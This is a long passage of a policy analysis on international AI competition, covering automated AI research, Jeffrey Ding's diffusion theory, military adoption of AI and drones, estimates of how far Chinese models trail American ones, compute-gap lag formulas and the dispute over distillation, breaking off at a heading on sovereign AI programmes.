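Machine learning research is easier to automate because its experiments run on computers. An AI system can write the code, run the experiment, read the result and try again. It may also acquire something like a researcher's judgement through practice. If it does, that judgement will be in its weights, and anyone who copies them will get it too. Scher lists preventing the spread of models that can do AI research as a separate measure.

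A state with such a model could have as many researchers as its chips could run. Kimi K3 serves as an illustration of the scale, though it may not be good enough for the job. One copy takes two servers with 16 H200s in total, so a state with 10,000 of these chips could hold:

10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 copies

Each copy can work for several users or agents at once, so the copies could amount to thousands of automated researchers, many more than the number of people DeepSeek lists on its papers. But running that many would leave the state no chips for their experiments. It would have to divide its compute between running researchers and testing their ideas, and a competitor with more compute could do more of both.

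In that case, the objection is right that automation would turn much of the talent shortage into a compute shortage. How much of it would change is uncertain, because nobody has publicly established how far compute already limits frontier research. A human expert who can tell in advance which experiments will fail would still be valuable, especially to a state with few chips. The leading companies would also have the best automated researchers first. If they kept those models to themselves, other states could fall further behind before they had a chance to catch up.

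## The view that putting AI to use is the limit

A state can have chips, weights and good researchers and still get little from AI if its companies, ministries and armed forces don't change how they work. Some analysts think making that change is the hardest part. Anyone can download a model in a few hours, but people take longer to learn how to use it, so models may spread faster than the ability to exploit them.

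Electricity is the usual example. Factories that simply replaced their central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and changed the factory's layout. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

### Why broad use can matter more than invention

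The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of economic power on cases like this. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which means it keeps improving, has many different uses across many industries, and has most of its effect in combination with other inventions. Screws don't qualify, because every industry uses them for the same job. Ding thinks AI is a general-purpose technology too.

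In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest gains the most from it, even if another country invented it. He rejects the older view that countries rise by dominating the newest industries. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review his cases in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Britain led the first industrial revolution because mechanization spread widely there. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but American manufacturers used machine tools in almost every industry, and American productivity grew faster. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, which boomed in the 1990s.

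Ding attributes these differences mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that teach large numbers of engineers to apply a new technology. Examples include evening lectures at mechanics' institutes in industrial Britain and university degrees in computer science in the computer age. Frontier developers compete for a different kind of talent. A few hundred exceptional people may be enough to train a frontier model, but a country needs many more competent people to put it to use in hospitals, factories and supply depots.

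The reviewers raise two serious objections. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, because it had far fewer people and then put up with decades of slow growth. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. That answers the point about Japan's size, but not the other possible causes of its stagnation. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well. Ding concedes this, which leaves him with the same problem Horowitz had with organizational capital. It is easy to call a country's training good just because the technology spread there.

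If Ding is right, being a few months ahead with the best model matters less than most people in the debate assume. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) takes this position and describes US-Chinese competition as a long contest to adopt AI rather than a short race to build one decisive system.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding argues that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, which he calls a diffusion deficit. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, measured this with the Global Innovation Index for 2020, which ranks countries on many indicators. He counted some as signs of innovation, such as the quality of a country's top three universities. He counted others as signs of diffusion, such as how closely businesses and universities work together. Then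 he averaged each country's world rankings, where a lower number is better:

| Country | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranked close to the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. This result depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, though by a smaller margin.

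Ding also reports that in 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he adds that by 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun projects to improve their business with data-based predictions. State-owned companies hesitated to put their data in the cloud, and censorship rules made it harder to release language models to the public.

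Most of these numbers are from before ChatGPT, and Chinese AI has changed quickly since. In the same 2023 testimony, Ding repeated his judgement that Chinese language models were years behind foreign ones; they are now months behind. His judgement was about invention, so this change doesn't refute the diffusion deficit, but it is a good reason not to rely on old adoption figures.

The Chinese government is also trying to close the gap. In August 2025 it announced AI+, a plan to spread AI through the economy and society. Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that under the plan, China would be about halfway to integrating AI into six critical sectors by around the end of 2026. He thinks the plan could fail for lack of venture capital, or because local governments waste money competing with each other. He also thinks it could succeed so fast that graduates lose their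 jobs before the state can respond.

A target is not evidence of adoption, but China has spread some technologies extremely quickly. Ding himself cites mobile payments and high-speed rail. But both depended on a few very large organizations, while AI+ requires millions of smaller firms to change how they work. Free Chinese models should remove one expense, but firms still have to adapt a model to their work, and Ding reports that Chinese companies found this costly.

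Adoption is slow outside China too. Ding cites a 2024 survey in which just 7 per cent of Americans and 1 per cent of Japanese used ChatGPT every day. His theory depends on whether American firms are learning to use AI faster than Chinese ones, and the figures from before 2021 can't show that.

### How armed forces adopted electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) extend the theory to armed forces. They disagree with Horowitz's (2018) suggestion that commercially driven AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Using electricity as an analogy, they argue that a military needs more than a dynamo to electrify. It also needs electricians, repair shops and suppliers for dozens of different uses, and it gets most of them from civilian industry. A country with a strong electrical industry therefore has an advantage in all of these uses.

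They mainly compare Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

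To check whether all of this could be explained by Russia being poorer than Britain, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which were just as new but had few other uses. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, and its best boats matched foreign ones. This suggests that poverty and conservative officers were not the whole problem. But this is one comparison between two countries, and the submarines still depended partly on the electrical industry, since Russia relied on Germany for their diesel-electric engines.

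Even countries with good electrical industries were slow to adopt radio. The US Navy could have used it from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had been masters of their own ships, and radio let people on land give them orders. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from the president to force the change.

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows the same timetable, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. Early adopters such as Britain had spread electricity widely through their forces only just before the First World War, so a rough version of the calculation is:

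1914 − 1871 (first practical dynamo) = 43 years

2012 (start of the deep learning boom) + 43 = 2055

Armies will probably adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity, because they already have computers and networks, whereas they had to buy generators and lay cables before they could use electricity. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the wait may have become shorter with each new general-purpose technology.

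### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

An army might struggle to use even an excellent model, for reasons that Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) take from economics in *Prediction and Judgment*. They describe machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. But a decision also requires data, action, and a judgement about which outcomes are worth having. Just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter, cheaper predictions make good data and clear judgement more valuable, and both are scarce in war.

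An earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorts military tasks on this basis:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

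The enemy can also move a task from one box to another. If a system becomes good at recognizing columns of tanks, the enemy can stop sending them or feed the system false data.

The economists' argument implies that an army that doesn't trust its junior officers will get less out of the same software. If commanders can decide in advance what to do about each prediction, they can automate the response and keep control at the top. Otherwise, more people lower down have to use their own judgement, and they need enough technical skill to notice when the system is wrong.

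Frontier models have weakened part of this argument. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that machines do not understand why their predictions matter, but a current model can read the rules of engagement and discuss how they apply to a particular case, so the line between prediction and judgement is harder to draw. However, how many civilian deaths a government will accept for a military gain is a political choice, and no model can make up for reports that nobody collected.

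### Drones and the war in Ukraine

Drones are a useful test of how much support a cheap system needs, because they look easy to acquire. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, argue that many countries can't use them well in military operations because the supporting architecture is complex and expensive. A surveillance drone is of little use without communication links, ground crews and analysts who can interpret its video in time. Forces also need experience coordinating many advanced machines. The full study, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, uses this argument to challenge the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) adds that most drones of the time were vulnerable to rifle fire and off-the-shelf software.

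AI is fairly similar. A state that downloads a model has the equivalent of the aircraft, but it still has to supply the data links, the technicians and the people who act on the result.

Ukraine is the obvious counterexample. Since 2022, both Ukraine and Russia, whose army is much larger, have used small, cheap drones on a huge scale. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, still saw drones as part of a long contest between hiding and finding in air warfare. But the 2016 argument gave little reason to expect that a country with modest means could make drones central to its defence within a few years.

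The Gillis were right that the aircraft was only part of the job. Ukraine trained pilots, set up workshops close to the front, and kept changing its equipment as the Russians learned to jam it. In 2024 it made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. Units can earn points for strikes confirmed on video and exchange them for new equipment, which gives the people at the front more say in what the army buys. Ukraine made these changes in training, command and procurement in about three years.

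War can therefore speed up organizational change a great deal, as it did with radio in the US Navy, because officers find it harder to defend an old way of working when it is getting people killed. A state at peace lacks this pressure, and if it waits for a war to reorganize, it may lose the war before it has changed. Ukraine's experience is mainly with drones and the software around them, so it shows how fast an army can change but not how much it would gain from a frontier model.

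### What the Chinese and American forces have changed

China's military is trying to buy AI. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in 2023 and 2024. The military wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including software to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul says the range of technologies shows how little the United States can do to constrain China's military modernization. The military also draws on civilian universities and private companies, which should help it manage the dependence on civilian industry that Ding and Dafoe describe.

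A request for proposals shows what an army wants, though, not whether a supplier delivered it or a unit learned to use it. Chinese specialists are less confident than the requests suggest. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found them worried about the military's sensors, its weak standards and testing, and how it collects and manages data. Many also had misgivings about using AI they didn't consider trustworthy enough. Experts may exaggerate such problems to get money for solving them, but these are mostly the shortages Goldfarb and Lindsay would predict.

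A military's command structure may limit its use of AI more than its equipment does. Sam Bresnick, quoted in CSET's *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, thinks China's centralized decision-making might impede its use of AI to support decisions. That seems likely for intelligence and planning, where junior officers have to question the system's output. Centralization should matter much less in logistics, where commanders can set clear rules in advance.

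The American military quickly bought access to frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini. An officer who uses it to draft memos saves time, but the website alone doesn't change who makes decisions or how units train.

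Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, discusses the rest of the job in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*. He says that combining people and AI well requires new training and standard operating procedures. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system more than its record justifies. Suppose that a system issues 1,000 assessments and is right 80 per cent of the time, but its users treat it as 95 per cent accurate:

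Errors they expect: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Errors they get: 1,000 × 0.20 = 200

They will probably miss many of the other 150. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, and people who know a lot judge it fairly well. Those who know a little are the most likely to trust it too much. A short introductory course could therefore make an army worse at using AI, at least for a while.

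Horowitz is fairly optimistic about this because armed forces know how to write procedures and train people to follow them. He also points out that they have used older kinds of algorithm for decades. But he doubts that a general chatbot trained on the internet would help to detect a missile launch faster, because detection depends on specialized data. So a military that buys the best commercial model still has work to do for many of the uses it cares about most.

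### Whether AI agents reduce the work

An AI agent can write the program that connects it to a database, test the program and correct its mistakes, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Wei and Solingen ask whether this might make AI a special case, a technology that drives its own adoption. If so, history would be a poor guide, and the integration limit would weaken as models improve.

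Goldfarb and Lindsay describe people in modern, data-heavy warfare as busy connecting systems, customizing software and dealing with configuration errors. Agents can already do much of this work. People also have to negotiate access to data that others hold, and while an agent can fill in the request, somebody with authority has to approve it. Security may get harder, because an agent that can read everything is an attractive target for an enemy.

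Agents might most help the countries with the weakest skill infrastructure. Ding cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that the country was short of 5 million people with AI skills. If agents do part of those people's work, the shortage matters less, and so does America's advantage in training engineers. But good engineers may get more out of agents than poor ones do, which would preserve or increase that advantage. Agents would also add to a state's need for chips, as automated researchers would.

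The US Navy's experience with radio is a reason to expect some delay in adopting AI agents, however good they become. The equipment worked, but captains didn't want it because it reduced their authority. An agent that lets headquarters check every decision a colonel makes will meet the same resistance.

### A single capability or a whole economy

Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades. He told the Senate committee that his analysis applied less to military power, where it may be right to focus more on who invents something first. He added that a military can be far quicker to field its first advanced system than to spread such systems through all its branches.

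The theory therefore doesn't settle how fast one dangerous capability can spread, because a single use may need only a few skilled people and no wider reform. Electricity had uses like that. After the French used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871, other countries quickly gave them to their armies and navies, although most took decades to electrify those forces. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but ten years later it lost at Tannenberg for lack of working communications.

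## Why Chinese models trail by months despite far less computing power

The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models match what American companies released only a few months earlier. This short lag is strong evidence against computing power being the main limit on frontier AI only if a sevenfold shortage should cause a much longer one.

### How far behind Chinese models are

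Some researchers compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. The results are similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. American models have had the highest score since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its published estimates of the gap between open and closed models.

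The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks in cyber security, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and looked for the American model that performed most like it (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for a model that another Chinese company released in June.

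Three estimates from the autumn of 2026 use other methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each major open model to the first publicly available closed model that had reached its score. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

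| Date | Source | What is compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, combined index | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January, combined index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
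| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | About 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between estimates of the gap comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On the list CAISI fixed before it saw any results, V4 was eight months behind. The gap was small in mathematics, where V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on three competition-style tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. It was large on PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps secret, where V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Even DeepSeek's technical paper put V4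 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The same pattern appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks. In 2026 open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, or on very similar ones. Private tests could also exaggerate the gap, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose setups may slightly reduce the models' performance. But CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain its findings.

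Old tests also make followers look better, because a test can't show who is ahead once every good model scores close to the maximum. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* tracks the gap across successive generations of benchmarks. On the earliest set, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

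The evaluator Arena ranks models by people's preferences. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it beat the best American models in Arena's rankings for building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on results like this. In the same month, British and American government testers found K3 well behind at cyber attack. Both results can be right, since a company can match its rivals at one popular skill and be months behind at another.

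Researchers also define the lag differently. A follower's score usually falls between the scores of two frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that counting from the earlier, lower-scoring model makes the lag too long and counting from the later, higher-scoring one makes it too short, so it is better to compare fitted trends. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind GPT-5 but five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

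Epoch AI's four-month figure has the same ambiguity. It corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The scores are also uncertain. The range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which is about nine months of progress at the frontier. Some of this uncertainty presumably affects all models alike and cancels out when we compare them, but a difference of a month or two between estimates still means very little.

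Finally, the lag changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed. Raschka points out that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, has kept its Model 2 private. All estimates of this kind therefore understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

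For work outside benchmarks, the longer estimates are probably more accurate, because a new problem is more like a secret test than a public one. I estimate a lag of six to nine months for most purposes.

A lag of that length can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI expresses each model's overall ability as a rating, in which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 was rated 800 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260:

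10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance (odds of 14 to 1).

### The access effect and the performance effect

A capability can become cheaper to copy while its inventor stays ahead. Chips and training methods improve, so each dollar spent on training buys more performance every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the biggest budgets move on to new capabilities.

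The access effect can be very large. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Among language models, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4 had in 2023, but it scored 146 on the index, compared with GPT-4's 126. OpenAI had trained GPT-5, which scored 150, using better methods and about three times GPT-4's compute.

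In this account, the biggest spenders discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow once the cost has fallen. The leaders keep their advantage unless a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Models reached that ceiling long ago in recognising handwritten digits. Contests such as financial trading have no such ceiling, because even a slightly better model can bring most of the rewards, and the same is often true in war.

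Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone learns about better methods at the same time. They note that the leaders have in fact increased their spending faster and keep some methods secret. Both widen the gap, while published model weights narrow it.

### How long a lag should a compute shortage cause?

Suppose that a leader has k times as much compute as a follower, and that both multiply their compute by g every year. Better methods also make each unit of compute a times as effective every year, for both of them. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows by a factor of g × a a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once this growth has made up the difference:

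(g × a)^lag = k

lag in years = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln a)

Two rates from earlier sections fill in the formula. The compute for frontier training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year, and the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, which makes a equal to 2^(12 ÷ 8), or 2.83. For a tenfold gap:

lag = 2.303 ÷ (1.435 + 1.040) ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

If the follower's compute never grows, it has to wait for better methods to make up the whole difference:

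lag = log₂ 10 × 8 ≈ 27 months

A state that built one data centre with a tenth of the leader's compute and never expanded it would need that long to match today's frontier. By then the leader would have moved much further ahead.

Newer growth figures change the answer only a little. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computing every year, their compute is growing 5.2 and 3.9 times a year, and a tenfold gap gives a lag of 10 months at Anthropic's rate and 11.5 at OpenAI's. This spending also covers serving customers, so the figures are only a rough guide to training. In Pilz and colleagues' paper, the largest training runs double in size every six months and the compute needed to classify images halves every nine. Those older rates give a lag of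 12 months. If compute growth slows to 2.5 times a year, which is about how fast the supply of chips has been growing, the lag lengthens to 14 months.

| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | Lag if both grow 4.2-fold a year | Lag if both grow 2.5-fold a year | Time to match today's frontier if the follower's compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 7 months | 13 months |
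| 7 times | 9 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 25 times | 16 months | 20 months | 37 months |

So a short lag doesn't show that compute is unimportant. The lag is short because the whole field is growing so fast. At 4.2-fold growth, the leader itself had only a tenth of its present compute 19 months ago, and today's methods get more out of the same chips. The lag also depends on the logarithm of the gap, so even drastic changes in compute have modest effects on it. Each time the follower's compute halves relative to the leader's, the lag grows by:

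ln 2 ÷ 2.475 ≈ 0.28 years, or 3.4 months

This calculation assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, so it can't prove that compute causes the lag. It shows that the observed lag is about what we should expect if the compute view is right. Individual models can deviate far from the rule. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times the training compute of GPT-5, but Grok 4, released a month earlier, scored lower. National shares of compute are also a crude measure, since each model comes from one company, and companies divide their chips differently between training, experiments and users.

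### How much is left to explain

A sevenfold gap should cause a lag of about nine months. We can also turn the formula around and ask what compute gap each measured lag would imply:

4 months: 2.3-fold gap

8 months: 5.2-fold gap

9 months: 6.4-fold gap

China's shortage of compute accounts for nearly all of the lag if the private tests are right, but if the public tests are right, Chinese developers have found ways to offset about two-thirds of their disadvantage. People who disagree about what else helps these developers are therefore partly disagreeing about which tests to believe.

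A comparison of two models suggests that something besides better methods is at work. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, or 11 times less. K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148, nearly as high. If methods double in efficiency every eight months, they should have saved a factor of about 1.6 in that time:

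11.4 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 7

That leaves a sevenfold saving unexplained. Some of it may come from the public tests in the index, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong.

But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also lagged by less than the formula predicts. This open-weight model, released two days before GPT-5, used about 13 times less compute than GPT-5 and scored 9 points lower. That gap is about eight months of progress, whereas the formula predicts nearly 13. So the formula may overestimate the lag even when no foreign company is copying anyone. However, OpenAI could have used its own stronger models to train gpt-oss, the method Chinese companies are accused of using without permission.

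### The dispute over distillation

The American government thinks distillation has done the most to help Chinese developers catch up. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones. Analysts told Osmonbekov that efficiency was also part of the explanation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made a similar accusation in July while asking for tighter export controls.

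The most detailed public evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to a company short of chips because it can pay once for an American model to solve a hard problem and then reuse the answer many times.

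A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a motive, since American officials want to justify restrictions and people close to Chinese companies want credit for their work.

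The documents show that distillation is widespread in China, but not how much it contributed to Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4. The projects they describe mostly improved smaller models, some with only thousands of examples, and many of the American models used were far from the newest.

The evidence about K3 is more direct. McGuire says in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that K3 often introduces itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes in a style similar to Claude Fable's. This is suggestive, though a model could also pick up Claude's name and habits from the many Claude answers posted online. The White House has accused Moonshot of taking data from American laboratories. It also says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, K3 is poor evidence that a company can do without American compute.

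McGuire accepts that distillation matters a great deal but rejects the view that it makes chip controls pointless. He argues that distillation replaces only part of the training process, so a company still needs chips for the rest and to serve its model. I think he is right. A good set of answers lets a follower do more with its compute, but it still needs compute to train a model on them.

### Engineering and published methods

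Chinese developers also design their models to need less computing. The food-delivery company Meituan trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It has 1.6 trillion weights, but it uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, by sending each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate the training compute with a standard rule, six operations per active weight for each token of training text:

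6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Training LongCat would have taken 33 times as many operations if it used all its weights for each token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, and training it took an estimated total of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming it learned from as much text as LongCat.

These savings help explain how Chinese companies can train large models at all. They explain less well why the lag is so short, because American developers can use the same design. Efficient engineering shortens the lag only if Chinese teams are better at it, or if American companies have so many chips that they don't bother to economize. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. That is some evidence of efficiency, but the comparison reflects the prices the companies charge, not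 only their costs.

DeepSeek's complaints about compute are hard to square with the idea that clever engineering has made it unimportant. In leaked remarks to investors in July 2026, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that it had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this ratio reasonable for running models, but for training they think one of Nvidia's best chips does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's. They estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could complete a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days. With 16,000, it would take:

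49 × 50,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 153 days

The final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model, so the whole project could occupy those chips for more than two years. DeepSeek seems to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important training, so it is better off than this estimate implies. Still, a company planning around such numbers has good reason to complain.

Published research also helps followers. The formula assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time, and open papers make that assumption more accurate. Published research may help less in future, however. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models continuously on feedback from users. Competitors can read about this method, but they can't use it well without many customers, and serving those customers takes chips.

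### What would separate the causes

The best way to measure the effect of distillation would be to train two copies of a model with the same compute, one with answers from American models and one without, and test both on secret questions. Chinese developers could do this fairly cheaply at a small scale, but they have little reason to publish the result, especially if it supports the American accusations.

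Without such an experiment, differences between a model's skills may still offer evidence of distillation. American companies block many requests for help with cyber attacks, so distillation should pass on less of that ability than of ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak cyber results as support for the accusations against Moonshot. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cyber security than overall, by about four months compared with six. Either its developer, Z.ai, depends less on distillation than Moonshot does, or weak cyber results aren't a reliable sign of distillation.

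Timing can also help show whether Chinese developers distil American models or develop the same abilities independently, because a company can't distil a model before it has access to it. If Chinese developers regularly matched new American abilities within days of their release, or reached them first, they must have developed them independently. A lag of several months leaves enough time for either.

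Policy changes should provide a better test in 2027. The November 2026 rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad should widen the compute gap, if governments enforce it. If it halved the compute available to Chinese developers, the formula predicts that the lag would eventually grow by about three and a half months. The lag might also grow if American companies stopped distillation. Because both efforts are happening at about the same time, we won't be able to tell from the overall lag which one worked. A shortage of compute should hold Chinese models back across most subjects and leave their developers with fewer experiments and users. Losing American models' answers should hurt most in the subjects where developers had relied on them most, even at companies with plenty of chips.

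## Why other wealthy states have not built frontier models

China has enough money and researchers to stay within months of the United States with far fewer chips. Other wealthy states have different shortages, so comparing them may help separate the effects of money, chips and people. The comparison can't be conclusive, because there are only a few cases and several states lack two of the three.

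### What governments are paying for

The broadest survey is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which lists government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. A project qualifies if a government has formally committed money or other resources to it, given it a national purpose, and is paying for actual computing, models or data. The minimum contribution is set low, at $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data, to include poorer countries. The first edition listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions in April 2026, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by index co-author Pablo Chavez. By August, the index listed 184 projects in 67 countries.

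The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that CNAS could find, and neither has a frontier model. But the totals combine plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't separate them. The index also leaves out governments that only buy access to commercial models, so it can't show how many consider that access good enough.

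Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, examines India, a large democracy with many engineers and a modest income per person, and the UAE, a small, rich monarchy. She concludes that full independence is unrealistic for most states and recommends "managed interdependence", building some parts at home and relying on several partners for the rest. Her essay is useful on how the two governments pursued sovereign AI, but it can't show which shortage held them back, because neither reached the frontier and she has no successful case to compare them with.

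### Six programmes compared

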